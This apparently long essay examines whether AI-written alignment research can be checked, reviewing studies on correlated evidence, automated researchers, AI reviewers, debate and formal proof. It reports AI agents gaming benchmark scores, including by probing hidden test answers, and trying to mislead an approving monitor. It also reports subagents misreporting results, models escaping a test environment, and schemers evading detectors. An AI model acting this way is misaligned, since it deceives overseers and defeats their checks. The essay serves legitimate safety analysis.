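Another commenter illustrated the dispute with invented numbers. In the example, early AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, later AI has a 99% chance of causing one. Spending a billion dollars on control lowers the 10% to 5%, while spending a billion on alignment lowers the 99% to 98%.

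| Spending | Chance of surviving both stages |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90% |
| Control | 0.95% |
| Alignment | 1.80% |

The commenter concluded that both were worth the money. But spending on alignment gains 18 times as much as spending on control, which supports Wentworth's ranking. The ranking depends on his pessimism about the later stage. If the risk at that stage were also 10%, and the same money halved it, the two investments would be worth the same.

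A laboratory that can check research well enough to catch deliberate sabotage will probably catch a lot of slop too. But checks that catch slop may still miss sabotage, because a saboteur can target the places where the laboratory doesn't look.

### Wrong results and wrong combinations

In the AI Security Institute's version of the argument, Bowkis and colleagues set aside scheming by the researchers' AI and divide the remaining errors into two kinds. They call the first an output-level failure, in which a single piece of research is wrong. For example, an experiment presented as a measure of honesty may measure something else. Such errors can spread. If an AI invents a flawed way to score alignment, every later study that tries to improve the score inherits the flaw.

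In an aggregation-level failure, every piece of research is correct within its stated uncertainty, but the assessment is still wrong because the team combines the pieces badly. Bowkis and colleagues illustrate this with ten papers that each provide evidence that the successor is not scheming, but that might all rely on the same theory of how models behave. They give no figures, so the numbers in the following calculation are invented.

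Before reading any of the papers, the laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that the successor is scheming. Each paper reports a clean result, meaning that it found no sign of scheming. A safe successor would produce a clean result 90% of the time, and a scheming one 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

odds of scheming after the papers = odds before × (chance of ten clean results if scheming ÷ chance of ten clean results if safe)

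The odds start at 1 to 1. If the papers are independent, each one divides the odds by three, because 0.3/0.9 is one third. Ten papers divide them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, leaving a risk of about 0.002%. A risk that low might well persuade a laboratory to go ahead.

Now let all ten papers share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the tests can't detect scheming, and a scheming successor produces clean results 90% of the time, just as a safe one does. The ratio in the formula becomes

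0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.1

The odds of scheming are therefore about 1 to 10, and the remaining risk is about 9%. That is more than 5,000 times the first estimate.

| Number of clean papers | Risk if independent | Risk with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |

A hundred papers would also leave 9.1%. Clean results from the first few papers nearly eliminate the possibility that the assumption is true and the successor is scheming. The remaining possibility is that the tests never worked, and more of the same tests can't make that less likely.

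Each paper ignored the chance that its assumption was false, but correcting that error in each one does not help much. With that chance included, a scheming successor would pass any one test 36% of the time instead of 30%. A team that used the corrected figure but still treated the papers as independent would calculate a risk of about 0.01%, which is far too low.

The laboratory would do better to study the assumption. Reducing the chance that it is false from 10% to 1% would lower the risk to about 1%. Basing five papers on one assumption and five on another would lower the risk nearly as much, if each assumption had an independent 10% chance of being false. The risk also depends on the initial chance of scheming. If that were 10%, the original ten papers would reduce it to about 1.1%.

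These remedies require the team to know what the papers have in common. Bowkis and colleagues trace shared uncertainty to the AI systems, the human reviewers and the research methods, and warn that some of it will be unknown. Papers can depend on each other as a group even when no two of them appear related. These dependencies can also change suddenly. For example, many papers might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training, and those papers would all fail at once if a successor learned to do so. The researchers think safety engineers' methods for mapping such dependencies may help.

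### How much laboratories already rely on AI

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human work. As recently as June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'.

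Newer figures are more mixed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's claim that agents complete without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

The best objection to premise 1 is that people still make the important decisions. OpenAI says that humans set priorities, assess results and decide what to deploy, and Help Net Security reports that agents rarely did high-level planning. If laboratories delegate work to AI but make these decisions themselves, they rely on AI much less than the workday figures suggest.

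However, the two are hard to separate. An AI that searches a successor for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to read an ambiguous response and what to report. Bowkis and colleagues point out that these small choices affect larger judgements, such as whether an experiment is valid. The amount of work matters too. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer imagines AI agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, which is a day's work for 5,000 people. A researcher may still have to press a button to approve each deployment, but would no longer notice if the agents were fabricating safety results.

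OpenAI's figures cover AI research in general and don't show how much of its alignment research the agents do. A laboratory could automate capabilities research and leave alignment to a small human team. Premise 1 would then be false for that laboratory, but its safety research would fall further behind its capabilities research.

### Which research people can check

Carlsmith thinks premise 2 is only partly true, and he divides research by how people evaluate it. In some work, they check whether a single number improves, such as a measure of how well a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, researchers judge experiments and interpretations, and new data or mathematical checks correct them over time. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, people can evaluate claims only by thinking and arguing. He considers humanity's record in this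 kind of research much weaker.

Much alignment research is normal science. For example, researchers have trained a model on insecure code and found that it became misaligned in other ways, and have traced how a model works backwards from a false answer to a justification for it. Other people can repeat such experiments, often in hours, and can examine a model more closely than neuroscientists can examine a brain. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating such research. He is more worried about conceptual alignment research, which includes finding new threats, developing overall strategies and writing safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe).

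His best reply to premise 2 is that the checkable work can improve people's ability to judge the rest. He proposes experiments on scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. For example, a laboratory could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then have physicists from other fields try to reproduce them with the AI's help. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people who missed them to notice. Thousands of automated researchers could run such experiments quickly. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests, so the plan's critics and defenders agree on much of what to do next.

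Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the Institute's paper, and his colleagues give a reason for caution in *Automation collapse*. They distinguish three ways to use AI in developing a safe training method:

1. People write the method, and AI fills in details.
2. AI invents the method, and people check it by looking at the results of experiments.
3. AI invents the method, and people also check its reasoning.

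Checking by experiment means that nobody has to follow the AI's reasoning, but the laboratory needs to know that its experiments would expose an unsafe model. If an AI-invented method produces a model that passes 200 tests, the results alone don't show whether a dangerous model would have passed them too, so someone has to argue that it would not. That argument has to meet the same standard as one for a method that people wrote themselves, so Irving and colleagues say that the second approach "collapses" into the first. The laboratory can avoid this only by checking the AI's reasoning, which is hard.

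They do not think the collapse is a reason to abandon automation, which might still make research much faster. They recommend writing the safety argument before the automated work starts. A laboratory with a good argument should also ask whether a simpler design would do, with less automation and a weaker model that is easier to contain.

Carlsmith accepts much of this. He says any adequate safety case is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. In the ten-paper calculation, for example, every test could be flawless normal science, and the final risk would still depend on a judgement about the assumption the tests share. Premise 2 is therefore more convincing for the overall risk assessment than for the experiments it cites. Carlsmith's proposed experiments might narrow the gap, but success with string theory would not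 guarantee success with safety cases, since string theorists can at least check one another's mathematics.

### Training AI for work that nobody can grade

Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve this problem. A sycophantic AI might endorse a bad business strategy, and one that cheats on tests produces broken software. Biologists who want AI to design better experiments also need a way to judge its suggestions. Carlsmith expects companies to work hard to evaluate AI work of this kind, and their methods may also work for alignment research. If so, AI systems might produce far fewer hidden errors by the time laboratories rely on them for safety assessments, which would weaken premise 3.

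He also sees limits to this. A laboratory that loses money on a failed training run can try again, but it may get no second attempt after a flawed safety case. The solutions may also arrive late if companies automate AI research first and turn to fields like biology only after AI has become much more powerful. Commercial pressure works best on errors that somebody eventually notices, such as a bad strategy that shows up in the accounts within a few years. A bad safety assessment may do the company no financial harm until the disaster it failed to predict.

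Bowkis and colleagues examine two ways of training AI to do hard-to-check tasks well. One is to train it on a related task that people can grade, and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, an AI might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then be asked to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, it has learned to predict the results of bad tests. The other approach is scalable oversight, which often divides a hard question into easier ones. Some of these will still require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a large one. Someone also has to combine the answers. Existing methods mostly treat them like the steps of a proof, but in a safety assessment the answers are uncertain and may share errors.

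Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) led to a long exchange on this problem. Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. He imagined Open Philanthropy, a large funder, believed human-level AI would arrive in 2050 and held an essay contest to find out what it was getting wrong. If its judges always chose the most reassuring essay, an AI trained on their choices would learn to reassure them.

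Clymer replied with a concrete scheme. People build an AI that faithfully simulates a top researcher working for three months. Several copies of it build and check a simulation of the same researcher working for six months, which helps to build one for twelve months, and so on up to decades. He argued that because each step is small, each simulation mainly has to make sure that the next one isn't faking good behaviour. Another commenter objected that many short efforts do not add up to one long one, and that the organisation Ought had tried something similar without success. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably very inefficient and said he had meant it as an illustration.

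His more general answer was to train AI to imitate how reasonable people change their minds, rather than what they currently believe. An AI that responds well to evidence could eventually reach conclusions its trainers would have rejected at the start. This addresses Yudkowsky's example, because the funder's judges might recognise good reasoning in a neutral case even if they dislike where it leads in their own. But trainers would then have to grade how the AI reasons, and they can also mistake reasoning that only looks careful for careful reasoning.

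Clymer's standard for handing work over to AI is that the AI should be more capable than the people it replaces in every way that matters for the task, and at least as trustworthy. To test capability, a laboratory might remove all the safety research of 2024 from an AI's training data and see whether the AI rediscovers it. He expects trustworthiness to be harder to establish. The rediscovery test would provide little evidence about premise 3, because it covers work that people have already managed to evaluate.

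The first AI in the sequence might not have to meet a very high standard. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a "Basin of Good Deference", in which an AI is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successor better in all these respects. Each generation then improves on the last, and early faults shrink. In the earlier invented example, a constant 2% chance of error per generation led to an 18% risk over ten generations. If the chance halved with each generation, the total risk would be about 4%.

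The post expresses confidence that something like this basin exists, but not that it is easy to reach. To get there, even an AI that isn't scheming must do good work on confusing problems where nobody can check its output well. The post puts the chance that the AI systems would manage the risks at perhaps more than 90%, given a good start and around a month's lead over outside threats. That figure is one researcher's judgement, and premise 3 casts doubt on the good start it assumes.

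### What a laboratory can learn by trial

The decisive test would be to give a superintelligence a real opportunity to take over and see whether it does. Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely run this test, but he argues that other experiments are still useful because people often make good predictions about situations they have never observed. Before handing his friend Bob a butcher's knife, for example, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him with it. Similarly, a laboratory could learn a great deal about a model from its behaviour in thousands of other situations and from its internal activations.

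The comparison with Bob works because Bob has probably not spent years pretending to be harmless, but a scheming model might be doing that. Staged deployment can reveal a model that is careless or openly hostile, but it gives little evidence about one that behaves well until it has a real chance of success. The overall safety assessment is mainly about scheming, so errors about scheming matter most, and premise 4 holds best for those errors.

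Carlsmith recognises that AI may subvert tests, and thinks research can help with this too. He also doubts that a superintelligence could take over as soon as it exists. It should be much easier to contain if a laboratory only examines its internals than if people use it for work. The laboratory might then find an error in its assessment after training the successor but before deploying it, a check that the researchers in Case A never made.

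A laboratory whose lie detector catches a model scheming still has to fix the model. If it retrains the model until the detector stops flagging it, the model may have learned only to evade the detector. A commenter on Clymer's post called this the central difficulty, because researchers mostly can't tell whether they have made progress or just made their detector useless. Clymer suggested keeping a second detector out of the training. If that detector also stops flagging the model, the model is more likely to have improved. He agreed that such work requires constant suspicion. His method also relies on an assumption like the one in the ten-paper example, since both detectors might fail for the same reason.

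Premise 4 is therefore too strong if it means that laboratories can learn nothing from trials. They can discover many errors in an assessment before release and some after a limited release, but they can't safely wait to see how a superintelligence behaves once it is able to take over.

### Whether laboratories would act on a wrong assessment

Outside organisations can also judge a laboratory's assessment of its models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes a secure environment on site, discussions with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Outside evaluators are less likely to want a particular release to go ahead, and they may ask questions that the laboratory's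 staff have stopped asking.

In the ten-paper example, outside assessors help most if they use a method that does not rely on the assumption the papers share. One independent paper with a clean result would lower the risk from 9% to about 3%. If the assessors repeated the laboratory's tests, or used similar AI systems to interpret them, the risk would hardly change.

AI systems less capable than superintelligence might also produce convincing evidence that racing towards superintelligence is dangerous, and people who believed the evidence would be more careful. A year after Wentworth published *The Case Against AI Control Research*, a commenter argued that the post gave this possibility too little weight. Carlsmith likewise expects automated research to be useful for producing such evidence, even if it never solves alignment.

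Evidence of danger is often easier to check than evidence of safety. An AI can show that a successor is dangerous by finding one case of serious misbehaviour, which people can then examine, but showing that the successor is safe requires ruling out all such cases. An AI that judges safety poorly could therefore still give useful warnings.

Such warnings can also be misleading. Irving and colleagues describe an AI that keeps rewording a harmless request until a mostly well-behaved model does something bad. The result looks like natural misbehaviour but would hardly ever occur in use. After a few false alarms, a laboratory might dismiss a real warning.

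Laboratories do sometimes stop when the danger is plain. OpenAI paused some of its training while it strengthened security and monitoring after its models escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Help Net Security. But a written argument that a future model might be dangerous is easier to doubt than an actual incident, and another commenter under Wentworth's post expected competition between developers to outweigh people's fear.

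Redwood Research is also pessimistic about how much time laboratories will have. It argues that they would ideally develop more capable models only after passing something like a safety case, but that this seems unlikely. If they are in a great hurry and can't get more time, handing the work to AI systems only slightly more capable than necessary may be the best option left, despite huge risks.

A laboratory in that position might release a successor even though its own staff consider the assessment weak. The result could be as bad as in Case A, but the laboratory would be knowingly taking a risk rather than acting in good faith on flawed advice.

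## How well AI-written research can be checked

The argument about AI-written alignment research depends on how often flawed work gets past the people or programs that check it. Since 2025, researchers have measured this in several settings. Checking is easiest when a program can score each result, and harder when experts or AI reviewers must judge whether a finished paper's conclusions are sound.

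### When a program keeps score

Anthropic published an experiment with automatic scoring in April 2026: *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. In the problem they chose, a small "teacher" model labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger "student" model learns from those labels. The aim is to make the student perform as well as if all the labels had been right. This resembles the position of people who supervise an AI more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

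(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and a correctly trained student scores 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a task about judging chat responses. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000. The comparison was tilted towards the agents because they worked for a combined 800 hours and could invent new methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones.

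The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often right, so they could label answers without using the teacher at all.
- In a coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked.
- They trained the same model many times from different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
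- They worked out some of the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

Wen and colleagues had chosen the chat task for the main result because it was harder to game. They then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding, and the other worked only on mathematics. In a third test, they used one of the top methods to train Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own systems. The improvement was half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect they adapted the method badly, but a laboratory that had looked only at the score of 0.97 would have expected a much larger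 improvement.

A common safeguard is to test a method on questions somewhat different from those used to develop it. This did not expose the shortcuts in mathematics and coding, because the harder test questions contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets. They could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if developers reward such agents only for results.

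Newer agents do even better on tasks with a score. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) compares 11 agents with human-built systems on six AI engineering tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human-built system on five of them and roughly matched it on the sixth. No other agent matched or beat the human-built systems on all six.

### Ten known alignment failures

A good score on one problem is weak evidence that AI can make a model safer in general. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying harmful requests. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, invented training methods for small, publicly downloadable models. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one processor, so the agents could try many methods.

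The scoring was designed to be hard to game. Each failure was measured on three to five benchmarks, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvements on them, so a method that achieved half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 33%. The agents never saw the test questions. Before each training run, they had to write a short paper describing the method, which they could not change after seeing the result. AI monitors compared the paper with the code and looked for forbidden shortcuts.

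For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had not used in their search. It also mostly did so in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The improvements carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods developed on only one did not carry over.

For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

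However, the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, which is most of what the agents did. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the model and preserved its general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the best favours lucky attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by two points, the top score would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct contest.

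Monitors flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that had to approve its plan. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and they may have had the same blind spots as the agents because they ran on the same model. The researchers also note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

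Another experiment comes close to Case A. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data to fix all ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit had also guided Sonnet 5's search, so the 65% may partly reflect how well the model learned to pass that audit.

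The researchers acknowledge that they measured only ten failures, checked only a few general abilities, and did not test whether the improvements survive further training. Their results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge. Agents also cannot improve a score for a failure that nobody has thought to measure. The assessment in Case A has this problem, because the laboratory has no test for a model that behaves well only when tested. Other failures might appear only after an AI has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow. The researchers worry that alignment would then progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback comes sooner.

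### When experts judge

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested AI agents on research that no program could score. For each of two unpublished papers, the researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. An author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading conference.

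Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too quickly. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted one of the questions and failed in much the same ways.

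In one paper, an AI agent studied how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. The agent tried six approaches and dismissed them all within the first 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it concluded that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, the expert who reviewed the paper, called this step "a huge leap". It was the paper's worst error, and it would be dangerous in a safety assessment, where an AI might try six tests for scheming, find nothing and conclude that there was nothing to find.

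The agents dropped their more exciting claims when the evidence went against them, and supplied code that reproduced every result. They did not hide or invent results to make their papers more attractive. This differs from the overselling that Greenblatt observed, and it shows that a paper can report its data honestly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

The checking worked in this case, but the reviewers had an unusual advantage. They had spent months on the same question and knew what a good answer looked like. Nobody in Case A has that advantage. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The study by Kirgis and colleagues covered only two papers, and some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. More capable models have appeared since.

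Ordinary peer review is much weaker than this. Kirgis and colleagues cite two tests by the AI conference NeurIPS, in 2014 and 2021, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A company that submits many AI-written papers and reports only the acceptances could therefore make its system look much better than it is.

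### When AI judges

If AI systems write more papers than people can read, other AI systems may end up reviewing them. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how badly this could go. The researchers had GPT-5 write papers reporting experiments that nobody had run, and had three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) review them. They set the acceptance standard using 200 real submissions to a 2025 conference that had accepted about 32% of papers.

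Fabricated papers that claimed unusually large improvements did best. The reviewers accepted 67% of them by a standard that matched the conference's acceptance rate, and 82% by a slightly more lenient one. They accepted 32% of the least successful kind by the stricter standard. Papers with no research behind them therefore did at least as well as real submissions.

At least one of the three reviewers raised integrity concerns about roughly 40% of the papers with inflated results, but the reviewers often recommended acceptance anyway. Depending on the kind of fabrication, o3 gave a passing score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged. The rates for o4-mini were higher but less reliable, because it flagged so few papers. A laboratory that looked only at the scores would miss these concerns.

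These AI reviewers are now old, and newer ones may do better. They also saw only the text of each paper, not the data or experiment records. Jiang and colleagues did not give the papers to human reviewers, so their results do not show whether people would have caught more.

Careful human checking may not catch deliberate flaws. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged safety research from sound research, though the best AI models probably did somewhat better.

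### Formal proof

Mathematics offers the most reliable check. If a proof is written in a formal language that a computer can process, software can verify it, however persuasive or deceptive its author is. In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, some of which had machine-checked proofs. For those, a reader needs to confirm only that the formal theorem matches the manuscript's claim. A mathematician still has to check the other manuscripts line by line for errors.

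Errors in AI-written research can be hard to find. In 2025, the alignment researcher Abram Demski described asking language models for new proofs in his own work. They often gave him plausible arguments that, on close reading, assumed what they were supposed to prove. With better models, he took longer to find the flaw. A colleague predicted that he would soon need a team of mathematicians to find it. Demski disagreed, because he could always ask for a machine-checkable proof and treat the attempt as a failure if the model could not produce one.

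Formal proof works only for claims that people can state exactly. A laboratory might prove that its monitoring software records every command a successor model issues. It can't formally prove that someone reading the records will recognise a plot, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a plot or a reliable model of the reader. Most of the safety assessment in Case A consists of claims like the second one. Formal proof could still make the rest of the assessment more reliable and leave reviewers more time for the parts that need judgement.

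### Independent replication

Replication is a good way to check whether an experimental result was luck. If an agent reports the best of 150 attempts, rerunning the winning method with new random starting points and new test questions gives a fairer estimate of how well it works. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they tried the agents' methods on new tasks and larger models, and found that one method did almost nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.

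Rerunning the same code is a much weaker check than repeating the research independently. Kirgis and colleagues' agents supplied a single program that reproduced all of a paper's results, but experts still rejected the paper because they objected to the choice of data and the conclusions drawn from it. A second run would have produced the same numbers and supported the same mistaken conclusion. To find such an error, another researcher has to start from the question and design a new experiment.

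AI systems are still poor at this harder kind of replication. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) gives agents 40 tasks from ten scientific fields and measures how well they rediscover published findings. The best agent scored only 21.5 on average, which the researchers call far from reliable. Different agents also tended to struggle on the same tasks, and the typical correlation between their scores was 0.77. If a laboratory asks a second AI to replicate a difficult result, the second may therefore fail for the same reason as the first.

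The benchmark measures how well agents rediscover human findings, but nobody seems to have measured how often independent teams can replicate AI-written alignment research. A laboratory could start by choosing some of its agents' results at random and giving outside researchers only the questions those results answer. The share of results they confirm would be more informative than another review of the papers.

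Even perfect replication could not check everything. Two teams that share a false assumption will confirm each other's results, as in the earlier example of ten papers that all relied on one theory. And no team can replicate the release of a superintelligence before it has happened once.

### AI critics

An AI critic looks for errors in another AI's work and reports them to a person or to that AI. It can read far more than a human reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents such critics, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. One critic identified the central flaw in a paper, which had concluded from the failure of six hand-made measures that no measure would work.

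The criticism did not improve the research. The critics listed serious and trivial faults together, and the agents treated them as equally important. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. When one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, the agents gave the recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

Over about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own critic never accepted a draft. This doesn't show that the critic could tell good papers from bad ones, because both papers were bad and a critic that rejected every paper would have done the same. Most of its verdicts were also milder than the experts'.

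Jiang and colleagues did include both kinds of paper. They mixed 50 fabricated papers with 50 real ones and asked AI reviewers to look specifically for fabrication. Only o3 did clearly better than guessing:

| Instruction to o3 | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Review the paper and check for fabrication | 82% | 45% |
| Only check for fabrication | 98% | 84% |

The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If one paper in ten were fabricated, only about 17% of the papers flagged under the first instruction would be fabrications, and only about 11% of those flagged under the second. People would have to investigate every flagged paper or start ignoring the warnings.

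Asking for the check also failed to make the panel stricter. With the added instruction, the share of papers that drew at least one warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. Half the papers were real, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. To make warnings affect decisions, Jiang and colleagues suggest that a flagged paper be accepted only if a senior reviewer overrules the flag.

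The two studies suggest that AI reviewers may respond too much to presentation. In one, the critics kept rejecting honest papers that were badly written and full of caveats. In the other, reviewers accepted polished papers that had no substance. The studies used different models and papers, so this interpretation is only a guess. Researchers could test it by giving the same critic a sound paper and a flawed one, each in a polished and a clumsy version.

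Critics probably do better when they can see how the work was done. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, a lead agent delegated tasks to other agents, which misreported their results in five known cases. The lead agent was told to check their work and caught all five. A reviewer with access to the experimental records could have seen at once that the papers in *BadScientist* described experiments that never happened. But records help less when every experiment is real and the mistake is in the reasoning. A critic that has learned the same mistaken theory as the author will then find nothing wrong.

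### Debate between AI systems

Debate is a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. The person may be unable to find an error in a long argument but able to recognise it once the other system points it out. Researchers hope that false claims are easier to expose than to defend.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024, using questions about stories that the judges had not read. The debaters had the text and could quote from it, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question.

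Alignment research has no equivalent of the story. In a debate about Case A, one side might point out that a deceptive successor would have passed the same tests, which would improve on the original assessment. But the judges would still have to decide how likely the successor is to be deceptive, and no quotation can settle that. They would have to compare two arguments about a system that nobody has seen in use, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

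Debate also can't expose an error that neither side recognises, and two copies of the same model are especially likely to miss the same errors. Wen and colleagues saw a related problem when they asked Claude to generate research ideas in advance. The ideas clustered around a few directions, and debate and further checking only reduced the clustering. A debate between different models, or between an AI and a human expert, might expose more errors.

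### Making AI less prone to slop

Demski proposes improving the AI itself, whereas the checks above all apply to research it has already written. He finds Wentworth's argument about slop plausible, and thinks current training makes models convincing faster than it makes them accurate. He wants AI systems that apply their knowledge wherever it is relevant, follow valid reasoning even when it leads away from the expected answer, and recognise gaps in their knowledge.

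He illustrates the proposal with two hypothetical futures, both starting when researchers invent a technique that makes models use their knowledge consistently. In the first, the researchers keep it secret because it would also speed up AI development. Two years later, a new model recommends safety measures that are extremely persuasive but inadequate. Laboratories adopt them and build more capable systems, and humanity soon goes extinct. In the second, the researchers publish the technique. AI develops faster, but the new model judges its own safety proposals realistically, and good arguments tend to win.

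The main objection is that the technique would also bring the danger closer. One commenter argued that a correct understanding of complicated subjects is what AI still lacks to become a dangerous superintelligence. If so, each day of progress against slop would bring that superintelligence a day closer. Companies would have to solve the problem anyway before they could build one, so safety researchers would gain nothing by solving it early.

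Demski accepts that such work would almost certainly make AI more capable. Another commenter, trying to reconstruct his argument, imagined techniques that would advance useful safety work by three days for every day they advance dangerous capabilities, but offered no evidence for that ratio. Demski thinks that comparing speeds misses something. If laboratories are racing anyway, he would rather they made fewer mistakes. He compares them to a reckless teenager who is likely to run off a cliff, and says he would give the teenager magic shoes that made him both faster and wiser. He calls the whole argument conjectural.

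The commenter who raised the main objection also doubted that sloppy AI could be so dangerous, because an AI that writes bad safety research should write equally bad research on making itself more capable. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether a change makes a model more capable and discard it if it doesn't, but they can't test its long-term effects as quickly. The experiments in this section support his reply. Agents outperformed human baselines when a program scored every attempt, but failed when they had to judge whether their evidence supported a conclusion. The same AI could therefore speed up the development of its successor and still write an unreliable assessment of the successor's safety.

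That makes slop a more serious problem, but it doesn't show that work against slop would help safety more than it helps capabilities. Much also depends on how laboratories respond when an AI admits ignorance. Demski concedes that sharing techniques that make AI more capable would be a bad idea if laboratories would go ahead even when their own AI did not think it was safe.

Kirgis and colleagues' agents could not report that they had found no answer, because the task required them to submit a paper. Researchers could repeat the experiment with that option added. A technique of the kind Demski wants should make the agents use it more often when their results are unsound, without making them give up on questions they can answer. If the technique did this without changing their scores on engineering tasks, that would be some evidence that AI can become less prone to slop without becoming more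 dangerous.

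## Advice on war, policy and large technical projects

In Case A, flawed advice causes a catastrophe by leading to the release of a dangerous AI. Without such an AI, the advice has to misdirect something else that can do enormous harm, such as a nuclear arsenal (Case B) or a self-spreading insect (Case C). The likelihood of these cases depends on whether governments would act on AI advice about such things and whether anyone would notice the error first.

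### From intelligence to a leader's decision

In Case B, an AI system estimates a 90% chance of an attack within the day, and ministers strike first. An error could survive at each stage between the satellite images and the order to fire:

1. Satellites record missile launchers leaving their base. The images are genuine, so checking the sources reveals nothing wrong.
2. The AI interprets the movement as preparation to fire. An analyst could disagree, but a defensive dispersal may look much the same from above.
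3. The AI turns the evidence into a probability.
4. Staff cut a long report to one page, and the alternative explanations may not fit.
5. Staff or an AI draw up the possible responses. If every option assumes that an attack is coming, waiting may not be on the list.
6. The leader decides within hours and can't inspect the earlier stages.

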